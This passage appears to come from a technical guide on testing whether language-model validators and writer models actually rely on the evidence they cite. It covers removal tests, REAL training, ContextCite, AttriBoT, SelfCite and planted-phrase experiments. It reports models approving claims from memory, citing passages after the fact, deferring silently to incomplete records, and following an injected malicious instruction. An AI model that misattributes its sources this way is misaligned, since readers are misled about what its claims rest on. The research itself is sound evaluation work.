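A claim about one trial's result rarely has fully independent support. A second trial would have its own figure, so it might support the general claim that such programmes reduce falls, but not the claim that falls dropped by 18% in the first trial. The closest thing to independent support would be an auditor's recount of the falls from the hospitals' incident records, but that would also miss any fall that nobody reported.

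The map should still include copies. The writer model may have used the press release rather than the trial report, and readers may find the press release easier to obtain. The entry for s3 should state that s3 derives from the trial report, so that a tester removes the two together and nobody counts them as two pieces of evidence.

### How to read a verdict that survives

When the verdict is still "supported" after a removal, there are three likely explanations. Other segments may be enough without the one that has gone, the segment may never have been needed, or the validator may be approving the claim regardless of the evidence. A further removal can tell them apart:

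| Explanation | Example | Further test | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validator ignores the evidence | It remembers a famous trial | Remove s1, s2 and s3, leaving s4 | Still "supported" | Give the claim to a person or another validator |
| Redundant support | The link to s1 | Remove s3, then s1 | The verdict changes when s1 goes | Keep the link and record both groups |
| Unneeded link | A link to s4 | Look for s4 in the minimal sufficient sets | It is in none of them | Delete the link |

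A tester should test the validator first. If the validator approves the claim whatever the pool contains, no segment ever becomes decisive, and s1 will look as useless as s4. A tester who skipped this step could delete every good link the claim has.

In the invented report with 200 claims, 47 kept their verdict both when the tester removed the linked segments and in the control removals. Suppose that removing the copies as well changes the verdict on 30 of them. The validator was using evidence for those 30, and the search for minimal sufficient sets will separate their sound links from the unneeded ones. A reviewer then reads the text left in the pool for the other 17 and finds copies that the search had missed, which support 5 of the claims. The validator approved the remaining 12 even though no text left in the pool supported them.

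## Validators that approve claims without evidence

In the invented report, 12 claims stayed "supported" when nothing left in the pool supported them, so the fault lies with the validator. The usual explanation is that the validator relies on memorised knowledge, but it may also react to the wording of a claim or approve almost everything, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

The problem predates language-model judges. Atanasova and colleagues cite 2019 work in which classifiers trained on FEVER could judge a claim from its text alone. Their own models detected that evidence was missing in 63% of cases when a deletion removed a necessary date, but in only 21% when it removed an adverbial modifier, such as "heavily" in "heavily revised". When the deletion removed a sentence, the models did worst on HoVer, whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles. In 200 of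 these cases, all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, but annotators judged it insufficient in 156 of them.

Atanasova and colleagues suspected that the models relied on either patterns in the claims or knowledge from earlier training, but did not distinguish between the two. Human annotators also struggled to leave common knowledge out of their judgments, which was one of their main difficulties in the test they had to pass before starting.

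### What models can judge from memory

Language models can judge many claims without evidence. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 across nine collections of claims on a measure of how well a model separates true claims from false ones, where 100 is perfect. It scored 99.5 on generated statements about cities and 62.8 on claims in many languages. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also finds that models can judge many claims without evidence.

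Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested Qwen3-14B on 2,513 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The model judged 75.3% of them correctly without evidence and 84.4% with it. High accuracy on well-known claims is therefore a poor indication that a validator reads its sources.

Lu and Setiawan tested whether such verdicts came from remembered events, using 2,554 AVeriTeC claims that contain names, dates or similar details. Qwen3-14B judged each claim from its own knowledge, first as written and then with those details masked by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model judged true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. These changes largely offset each other in overall accuracy because about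 two-thirds of the claims are false. For "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", masking lowered the probability that the model gave to "true" from 1.00 to 0.00.

Lu and Setiawan point out that masking also removes information. Nobody could confirm that an unnamed country has a vaccine against an unnamed disease, so even a model with no memory of 2020 might reasonably doubt the masked claim more. To estimate this effect, they repeated the experiment with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017 and predates 97.5% of the claims. Masking raised the share of true claims it recognised from 39.4% to 68.6%, and they conclude that memory explains most of Qwen's drop.

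That control is weak because GPT-2-XL scored 60.6% on the unmasked claims, less than it would have scored by always answering "false". Its reaction to placeholders may therefore be a poor guide to Qwen's. Lu and Setiawan also found that masking lowered Qwen's confidence about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, which a general shift towards answering "false" would not explain. But Qwen's confidence in the false claims was mostly low already, so it had less room to fall. Memory probably accounts for much of the drop, though the experiment can't measure how much.

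The prompt also told the model to use its own knowledge. The result shows what a model can do from memory alone, but not whether it would rely on memory over evidence it was given to read.

### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng and colleagues tested that directly with Fact-Ablated Evaluation, the multi-round removal test mentioned earlier. After each verdict, software deletes the sentences the validator cited, for four rounds in all.

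In one example, Llama 3 8B checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the software deleted the sentence that stated this, the model still approved the claim and cited another sentence that didn't support it. Similarly, a writer model writes a claim first and then attaches a citation that fits.

Let a₀ be the share of claims that the validator labels correctly with the full text, and aᵣ the share it still labels that way after r removals. The correct label at the start is always "supported" or "refuted", so a validator that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information", and aᵣ should fall to zero. The three scores, usually multiplied by 100, are:

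Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

End-State Retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

A higher score is better on all three, although two of the names suggest the opposite. "End-State Retention" measures the share of correct verdicts that the validator has *lost* by the last round, and a high "Ideal Offset" means that it stayed close to ideal behaviour. On FEVER the results were:

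| Validator | Accuracy with full text | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL training | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

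The scores can be converted back into percentages of claims. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 83% of the claims correctly at first, 47% after one removal and 27% after four. For GPT-4o-mini, the percentages were 87%, 39% and 19%.

The Ideal Offset doesn't divide by a₀, so it makes an inaccurate validator look better than it is. On Climate-FEVER, a collection of climate claims, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite labelled only 48.6% of claims correctly, so its Ideal Offset would have been 51.4 even if no verdict had changed.

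### Training with the evidence taken away

The last row of the table comes from Deng and colleagues' training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). It shows the model every training claim twice. With the full text, the model should give the correct verdict and cite the right sentences. With those sentences deleted, it should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. If E is the full text and L the sentences labelled as evidence for claim c, training minimises

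loss = −log p(correct verdict, L | c, E) − log p("not enough information", ∅ | c, E without L).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the right answer when the evidence is present, but only 0.2 to "not enough information" when it is missing. With natural logarithms, the two loss terms are 0.11 and 1.61, so nearly all the loss comes from the model's failure to withhold its verdict when the evidence is missing. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the first term, so it does not discourage a model from repeating a verdict after the evidence is removed.

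REAL needs complete evidence labels. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim but often left other supporting sentences unmarked. If such a sentence stayed in the text, REAL would teach the model to reject a claim that the text supports. Deng and colleagues therefore used three language models to search for more evidence and added the sentences that a majority selected.

Although Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on FEVER, its Immediate Sensitivity was also between 92 and 96 on three other collections: Climate-FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims) and Check-COVID. The method also raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on FEVER from 60.0 to 99.0.

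REAL can lower accuracy, though the effect varies a good deal between datasets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy by half a point on FEVER, raised it by one point on Check-COVID, and lowered it from 84.5% to 74.9% on Climate-FEVER. A version with the extra labels but without the second term reached 84.8% on Climate-FEVER, so the training on missing evidence seems to be responsible for the drop. Every claim in the evaluation had evidence, and many of the additional errors were probably needless verdicts of "not enough information". Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources, which the model may treat as a document with a piece missing.

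A validator for an evidence map should also find the right evidence, and REAL did this better than ordinary fine-tuning. When Deng and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the validator had cited at least one labelled sentence, REAL scored 68.7% on Climate-FEVER and ordinary fine-tuning scored 61.9%.

### Does a surviving verdict come from memory?

Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the evidence. The scores alone don't establish this, because a model can also keep its verdict by relying on the text that wasn't removed.

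The software deletes only the sentences that the validator cites, and validators don't cite all the evidence. GPT-4o-mini cited 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had labelled as evidence, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 69%. About 30% of the labelled evidence therefore remained in the text when the validator gave its second verdict, along with any unlabelled copies. Deng and colleagues accept that redundant and unlabelled evidence makes it hard to tell whether a validator is reading the evidence or recalling the answer. They addressed this problem in the training data, but the evaluation still depends on the validator's own citations.

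If a validator keeps its verdict because evidence remains in the text, further removals should eventually change that verdict, but they should not if it is relying on memory. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its correct verdicts after one removal and 1% after four. Many of the verdicts that seemed to come from memory after the first round may therefore have relied on evidence the validator had not yet cited, although a validator may also become less likely to approve any claim as the text shrinks. On FEVER, the same model still kept 22% after four rounds. Memory is a more plausible explanation there because FEVER's claims concern facts from Wikipedia, which models recall well.

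The score of 10.8 after ordinary fine-tuning may also reflect the choice of training claims. Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information" because these would have needed a separate search for documents. The remaining claims had only two correct verdicts between them, so the fine-tuned model may have learned never to give the third. It kept 89% of its correct verdicts to the end, which leftover sentences can hardly explain, since it had cited 85% of the labelled evidence. But it could have kept those verdicts without relying on memory.

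Leaving out those claims also limits what the study shows about REAL. REAL's model was trained and tested on texts from which software had cut the decisive sentence. A validator for an evidence map will more often be given an intact text that doesn't settle the claim, such as s4 in the falls example. Small classifiers have learned to recognise placeholders without recognising weak evidence, and REAL's model could similarly have learned to recognise cuts rather than insufficient evidence.

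To test more directly whether Llama-3.1-8B was answering from memory, Deng and colleagues recorded its internal state just before it answered, first with all the evidence and then after each removal. They compared the shift with the model's state when a prompt gave only the claim and asked for general knowledge. On three of the four collections, the state of the model without REAL training moved towards the general-knowledge state as they removed text, while the REAL-trained model's state mostly did not. This fits their explanation, but removing evidence also makes the input more like the claim-only prompt, so some movement would be expected even if the verdict didn't come from memory.

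Two further runs would separate the explanations better. One is the no-evidence test. The other uses an invented twin: a claim and evidence with the same structure as the originals but about people, places and results that don't exist. No model can remember an invented trial. The tester removes the evidence from both versions and compares the verdicts:

| What keeps the verdict at "supported" | Real claim, linked evidence removed | Real claim, no text at all | Invented twin, linked evidence removed | Invented twin, no text at all |
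|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Supported | Supported | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Evidence left in the text | Supported | Not enough information | Supported | Not enough information |
| Wording, or a habit of approving | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The no-evidence column is the least reliable, because an empty evidence field may itself lead the validator to withhold a verdict. A fairer test fills the field with a few passages on an unrelated subject. The twins should also stay private, since published ones may end up in the next model's training data.

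Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a large scale in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models to judge each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if its verdict never varied. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Excluding claims it declined to judge, GPT-4o-mini was confident about 96% of the claims and confidently wrong about 34%.

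The researchers then showed each model accurate evidence about the claims it had confidently misjudged. GPT-4o-mini corrected itself in 25% of these cases, DeepSeek-v3 in 41%, and no model in more than 44%. Some of the evidence may not have settled the claim, but these rates are hard to explain unless models sometimes rely on memory over evidence they can see.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models false evidence against claims that the models had judged correctly and with confidence. DeepSeek-v3 kept its verdict in 72% of these cases and Llama3-8B in 30%. The researchers count keeping the verdict as a success because they want a fact-checker to reach the truth, but it is a fault in a validator for an evidence map. If someone edits s1 to say that falls rose, the validator should report that s1 no longer supports the claim, regardless of what it learned about the trial in training.

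To rule out memory, they also used 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. Such claims are easier to collect than invented ones, but they won't rule out memory in newer models, whose training data will cover the same events.

### Newer validators

The models in Deng and colleagues' study are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not carry over to current models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, which are newer but still fairly small, on 300 AVeriTeC claims. In one run, each claim came with the evidence that annotators had collected and some passages written for other claims. In a second run, they withheld the evidence and supplied only passages written for other claims on related topics.

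With the evidence, the 9B model returned a definite verdict (anything other than "not enough information") on 203 claims and the 27B model on 146. Without it, the 9B model still returned a definite verdict on 43 claims and the 27B model on 21. Only 33 and 17 of these matched the model's earlier verdict, so about 16% and 12% of the original definite verdicts survived. In Deng and colleagues' first round on FEVER, between 25% and 56% of the untrained models' correct verdicts survived. Newer models may depend more on evidence, but this test also removed the evidence far more thoroughly, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

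Most of the verdicts without evidence matched the reference label (27 of 43 for the smaller model and 17 of 21 for the larger). Pavlíček and colleagues caution that some of the other passages may have been relevant to the claim after all, and that the models may have answered from memory.

The 27B model was also more cautious when the evidence was present, and it matched the reference labels on 156 claims, compared with 186 for the 9B model. One claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the jail sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The 27B model answered "not enough information".

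The 27B model was right for an evidence map, because a reader can't confirm from that passage that these two men were the ones sentenced. The map needs another segment that names them. Some of a strict validator's apparent errors will be of this kind, so it is worth reading a sample of the disagreements before choosing a more lenient validator.

### When a record replaces reading

A validator can also neglect the text because something else in its input seems to settle the matter. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied validators that check whether a cited document is still in force. Such systems often supply an amendment record, which lists the documents that newer ones have replaced but is seldom complete.

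The researchers used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which standards have replaced others. They used 48 of these replacements to generate answers that cite the replaced standard. They also generated three kinds of correct answer: those that cite the new standard, those that cite the old standard for a date when it was still current, and those that cite an older standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced. The validator saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed from the abstracts. It got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave the replacement as the reason.

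With a correct record, the validators caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, which a simple lookup would also have done. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The texts in front of the validator had not changed. These are the numbers caught out of those 24:

| Validator | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
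|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every validator did worse with the damaged record than with no record, and the validators made no comment on most of the answers they missed. A second random choice of links gave the same pattern. Gemini even missed that a document titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic" had replaced a standard numbered 1142.

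The accurate wording "no replacement recorded" helped very little. A warning that called the record incomplete or unverified helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude much more, although Claude had lost so few catches that its recovery could be due to chance. But the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 had never mistaken an update for a replacement when it had the record without the warning, but with the warning it did so for 8 of the 48 updated standards, as often as with the texts alone. The validators seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

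In a later trial, Shah and colleagues let the validators report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, GPT-5.5 for 2, Gemma for 3 and Claude for none. Gemini had therefore approved some citations earlier without mentioning a conflict that it could report when the reply format allowed it.

The models had some reason to trust the record, since the prompt presented it as an official lookup and did not suggest that it might have gaps. The study also covers only one kind of document and a few cases. But its larger models are closer to current ones than any in Deng and colleagues' study, and their errors did not depend on remembering the standards. An evidence map contains similar records, such as an earlier verdict or a field that marks a source as checked. A validator that sees these records may repeat them, and a removal test that deletes only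 the segments will leave them in place.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) includes this one in its prompt for GPT-6 Astra: "Judge only from the supplied evidence. Do not use outside knowledge." Such an instruction is sensible but not enough. Deng and colleagues' published prompt for judging from evidence also instructs the model to verify strictly against what it receives.

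Such an instruction made Qwen3-14B's verdicts depend a little more on the evidence, by a rough measure from Lu and Setiawan. They gave the model either all the evidence for a claim or only the evidence they could date to before the claim, which was often none. Having all the evidence raised the model's F1 score by 7.9 points under an ordinary prompt and by 9.0 points when the prompt told it to use only the evidence.

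A validator that must quote its evidence can still reach a verdict when the relevant evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, a program checks that the quotations exist, and a third call judges what each one shows. When the researchers withheld the evidence, the 9B model reached a definite verdict on 38 of the 300 claims with this procedure, compared with 43 when it judged alone. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The procedure refuted it with a genuine quotation that had nothing to do with animals, from a passage about a different story that came from a prank website called React 365. When the 27B model judged the quotations instead, definite verdicts fell to 25.

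In that procedure, the model in the final role can't see whether a quotation was offered for or against the claim. The researchers hid this because earlier work had found that a score in the input shifts a judge's verdict towards that score, even when the prompt says to ignore it. For the same reason, a validator's input should leave out this information, along with earlier verdicts and "checked" labels. If a record has to stay in the input and is known to have gaps, the prompt should mention the gaps, and the tester should count the extra false alarms.

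For those who can train their own validator, training improves it more than any prompt does. Atanasova and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of REAL's idea in 2022, adding training examples from which software had removed necessary evidence. This raised one small model's F1 from 58.5 to 72.9 on a test of whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. REAL's gains are much larger, but anyone who adopts it should test the trained validator on texts that don't settle the claim even though nothing has been removed from them, and count how many sound claims the validator now rejects.

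Sun and colleagues propose a method that weighs a model's memory against the evidence when the two disagree. The method is designed to make verdicts more accurate, but it is unsuitable for checking links, where memory should have no weight.

People who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can hide what it might recognise. Lu and Setiawan masked only the claim, which made it impossible to verify. If software instead replaces each name with the same placeholder in both the claim and the evidence, a reader can still check one against the other. For example, "the Northfield trial" becomes "Trial A" everywhere, so the validator has to read the segments to learn what happened in it. Dates and figures usually have to stay because the claim depends on them, and a very famous result may be recognisable from its figures alone.

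Suppose a tester masks the names in the 12 claims that the validator approved without support. For 9 of them, the validator now returns "supported" with the linked segments and "not enough information" without them. It had been approving these claims from memory, so the earlier test couldn't show that their links work. The map can keep those links once someone has read the segments. The validator still returns "supported" for the other 3 without any relevant segments. Masking names can't help if the approval comes from the claims' wording or from figures the validator recognises, so a person should judge those 3.

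## Whether the model used the source it cites

Removing segments from the validator's input can't show whether the writer model wrote the falls claim from memory and cited s1 and s2 afterwards. To find out, a tester has to run the writer model again.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. It could produce the same output, "Berlin" with a citation to the first document, either by taking the answer from that document or by generating it from its training and then finding a document that agreed.

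Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The last condition is reliance. A system that writes a statement from memory and only then searches for a source can't meet it.

### Leave-one-out attribution

The basic measure of reliance is *leave-one-out attribution*. Software removes one segment from the writer model's context and measures how much less likely the original statement becomes. The model doesn't have to write anything new. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a program can feed it the finished sentence and multiply the probabilities of the words. For a statement r, a context C and a segment s:

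score(s) = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without s)

Suppose that, given s1 (the fall rates), s2 (the ages) and s4 (the six hospitals), the writer model assigns the falls sentence a probability of 0.20. A sentence can have a low probability even if the model relied on sources to write it, because the model could have worded it in many other ways.

| Segment removed | Probability of the sentence | Score |
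|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – |
| s1 | 0.004 | 3.91 |
| s2 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| s4 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Removing s1 makes the sentence 50 times less likely, so the score is the natural logarithm of 50, or 3.91. The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so this fall scores higher than a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, which is larger in absolute terms. If the model had written the sentence from memory, removing s1 might have lowered the probability only to 0.17, for a score of 0.16.

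Many commercial services don't return the probability of text the user supplies, so a tester can instead have the model write the passage 20 times with the source and 20 times without it, and count how often the claim appears. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines such a score as the probability of a claim with a document present minus its probability with the document removed. The estimate is rough with 20 runs each way, and someone has to decide when a differently worded sentence makes the same claim.

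Leave-one-out attribution also takes many model runs, one with the full context and one more with each segment removed. If each segment is a sentence, a context of 300 sentences needs 301 runs.

### ContextCite and its failures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by removing many sentences at once. For each run, ContextCite keeps or removes every sentence at random, with equal chances, and records the probability p of the original statement. After 32 runs, it fits a formula to the results:

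log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the run kept the first sentence and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The left side is the log odds of the statement because predicting p directly could give impossible values, below 0 or above 1.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of sentences the statement depends on, but only logarithmically with the number of sentences in the context.

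Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by removing the top-ranked sentences. Removing them lowered the statement's probability more than removing the sentences ranked highest by the model's attention weights or by similarity in meaning to the statement. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a dependable substitute. ContextCite can also expose tampering. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

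The researchers expect the formula to fail when several sources contain the same information. Suppose the trial report contains s1 twice, and the log odds of the falls sentence are 0 if either copy is present and −6 if both are missing. Leave-one-out attribution gives each copy a score of zero, because the other remains. Random removals take out both copies in about a quarter of the runs, so an ordinary straight-line fit gives each copy a weight of 3. The fit correctly marks both as influential but wrongly predicts that removing one would lower the log odds by 3.

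With ten copies, only one random version in 1,024 would lack them all. The 32 runs would probably include no such version, so every copy would score about zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few runs to check the formula's predictions. This check would probably reveal the error with two copies but not with ten, since those runs would almost certainly all include a copy too. It is safer to find the copies first and remove them as a group, as in a removal test on the validator.

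ContextCite can also give a low score to a source that fully supports a statement, if the model had already learned the fact in training. That score is correct, because ContextCite measures how much the model relied on the source, but a user could easily think it means the citation is bad.

The test can also fail when a statement follows from an earlier one. In the researchers' example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source for the birth year has little effect on the second sentence, because the year is still in the text the model has already written. Research reports often repeat their main figures in a summary and a conclusion, so a tester should check each figure where the writer model first produced it.

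Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that removing a sentence can leave the next one referring to something that is no longer there, as with the nurses and the bed alarms. Scoring an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it, although the same runs can be used to score every statement in the answer.

### Reducing the number of model calls

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation. When two runs begin with the same text, the model's internal calculations for that text are identical, so the software stores and reuses them. This should in theory halve the work, but in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the scores.

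AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the few paragraphs that matter most. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take several documents to answer, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

Scoring is faster still with a smaller model of the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one calculates how much each removal lowers the answer's probability. For answers by Llama 3.1 70B, scores from an 8B model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and scores from a 1B model correlated at 0.88. Combining these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than writing the answer.

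The small model is a risky substitute for testing whether the large model wrote a sentence from memory, because a 70B model has memorized facts that a 1B model hasn't. If the large model wrote the falls sentence from memory, the small model might still need s1 to give that sentence a high probability, and its score would wrongly suggest that the large model relied on s1. The correlations cover all kinds of sentences and don't show how often this happens. AttriBoT can also use the small model only to discard unimportant segments and then run the large model on the rest. For an evidence map, the large model should always score the cited segments, which are few.

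AttriBoT's approximations come with no guarantee of accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved one for a different method. If ε sets the size of the acceptable error, their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score, with 99% probability, using a number of model calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

This expression doesn't include the length of the context, so for the same accuracy, a context of 100,000 words needs no more calls than one of 10,000. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of calls by about 14. The researchers also proved that any method limited to the same kind of call needs at least this many, up to a constant factor, unless the context is so short that testing every segment takes fewer.

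Their algorithm treats deletion as a gradual reduction in the model's attention to a segment, until the segment has no effect. It calculates how the statement's log-probability responds when many segments vary together in random proportions, rather than deleting them one by one. It estimates each segment's separate effect from several such calculations, and directly tests the few segments whose estimates are most uncertain.

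The guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that the effects of segments acting in combination fade quickly as the combinations get larger. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it has to calculate these effects. The only experiment used a 1B model and 12 short passages, one of which reported that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 passages directly may be faster. Like leave-one-out attribution, the algorithm also misses duplicated sources, so two copies of s1 would still score about zero each.

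### Using removal to choose better citations

Chuang and colleagues use a similar measurement to improve a model's citations. Their method, SelfCite, gives each proposed list of citations a reward, which is the sum of the probability drop and the probability hold defined earlier. With L as the cited text, the sum reduces to:

reward = log p(r | L) − log p(r | C without L)

Here are three possible citation lists for the falls sentence, using the same invented probabilities as before:

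| Cited | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 3.91 | −1.49 | 2.42 |
| s1, s2 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 4.61 | −0.11 | 4.50 |
| s1, s2, s4 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The reward correctly favours citing s1 and s2 over citing s1 alone, but adding s4, which is irrelevant to the claim, raises the reward slightly further. SelfCite had the same tendency to over-cite, so the researchers excluded lists of more than 384 tokens unless the list was a single sentence. To keep the model from learning that longer lists are better, they also had to add random citations to the examples it was trained to avoid. Without this step, citation precision on HotpotQA fell from 82.3 to 62.9.

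Chuang and colleagues started with an 8B model that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. Its citation F1, averaged over five datasets, was 73.8. Generating ten candidate lists for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 77.5. Training the model on such choices raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 runs per answer. On HotpotQA, F1 rose from 64.1 to 66.6 with only the drop half of the reward, to 67.0 with only the hold half, and to 68.8 with both.

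These F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences *supported* the statement. So SelfCite selects citations by how much the model relies on them and gets better support, which suggests that the sentences a model relies on usually support what it writes. The scores don't show how many of the remaining citations the model added after the fact.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

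Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation without using probabilities. Their model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They asked it real search-engine questions, added a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites the documents it used should not cite another document merely because it contains that phrase.

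Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the phrase was in a random document, 57% when it was in a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was in a document the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested a single model, but *The Deterministic Horizon* gives 57% as the upper figure for "current" systems. It is better to treat the 57% figure as a historical result about one model from 2024.

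Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a control the original lacked. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software then took four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences, added them to the end of a passage the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. The originally cited passage stayed in the context.

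One question asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When the software added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

The control is a run on the same context without the planted words. Subtracting its result gives the effect of the planting itself:

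attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original context, and with randomness turned off the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate, which was 14.0% on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web pages and has longer answers, while the other three use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate, and they warn against quoting a figure from one dataset as a property of a model.

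They also tried swapping in a passage from an unrelated question and planting the words there. Because this changes both the passage and the words in it, they needed a control that swapped the passage without planting the words. In that control, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so subtracting the control rate left most of the raw rate.

The control made a much bigger difference when the software planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose the tester counts any citation of that passage, anywhere in the new answer:

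| Dataset | Cited with words planted | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

The raw rates of 79% to 90% overstate post-rationalisation because the software chose passages that the answer already cited. The control rate was therefore 100%, and planting the words made citations of the passage less common. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that had supplied the words, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

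The control also casts doubt on a choice in the original experiment. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, to ensure that the model was repeating the same statement. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had written them before. Khan and Bhuyan's lower rates don't prove that 57% was wrong for Command R+, since the model, the choice of words and the counting method all differed.

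### Rewarding correct answers didn't help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had built all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a program confirmed that its final answer was correct. Learning to find better answers might also teach an agent to cite more faithfully.

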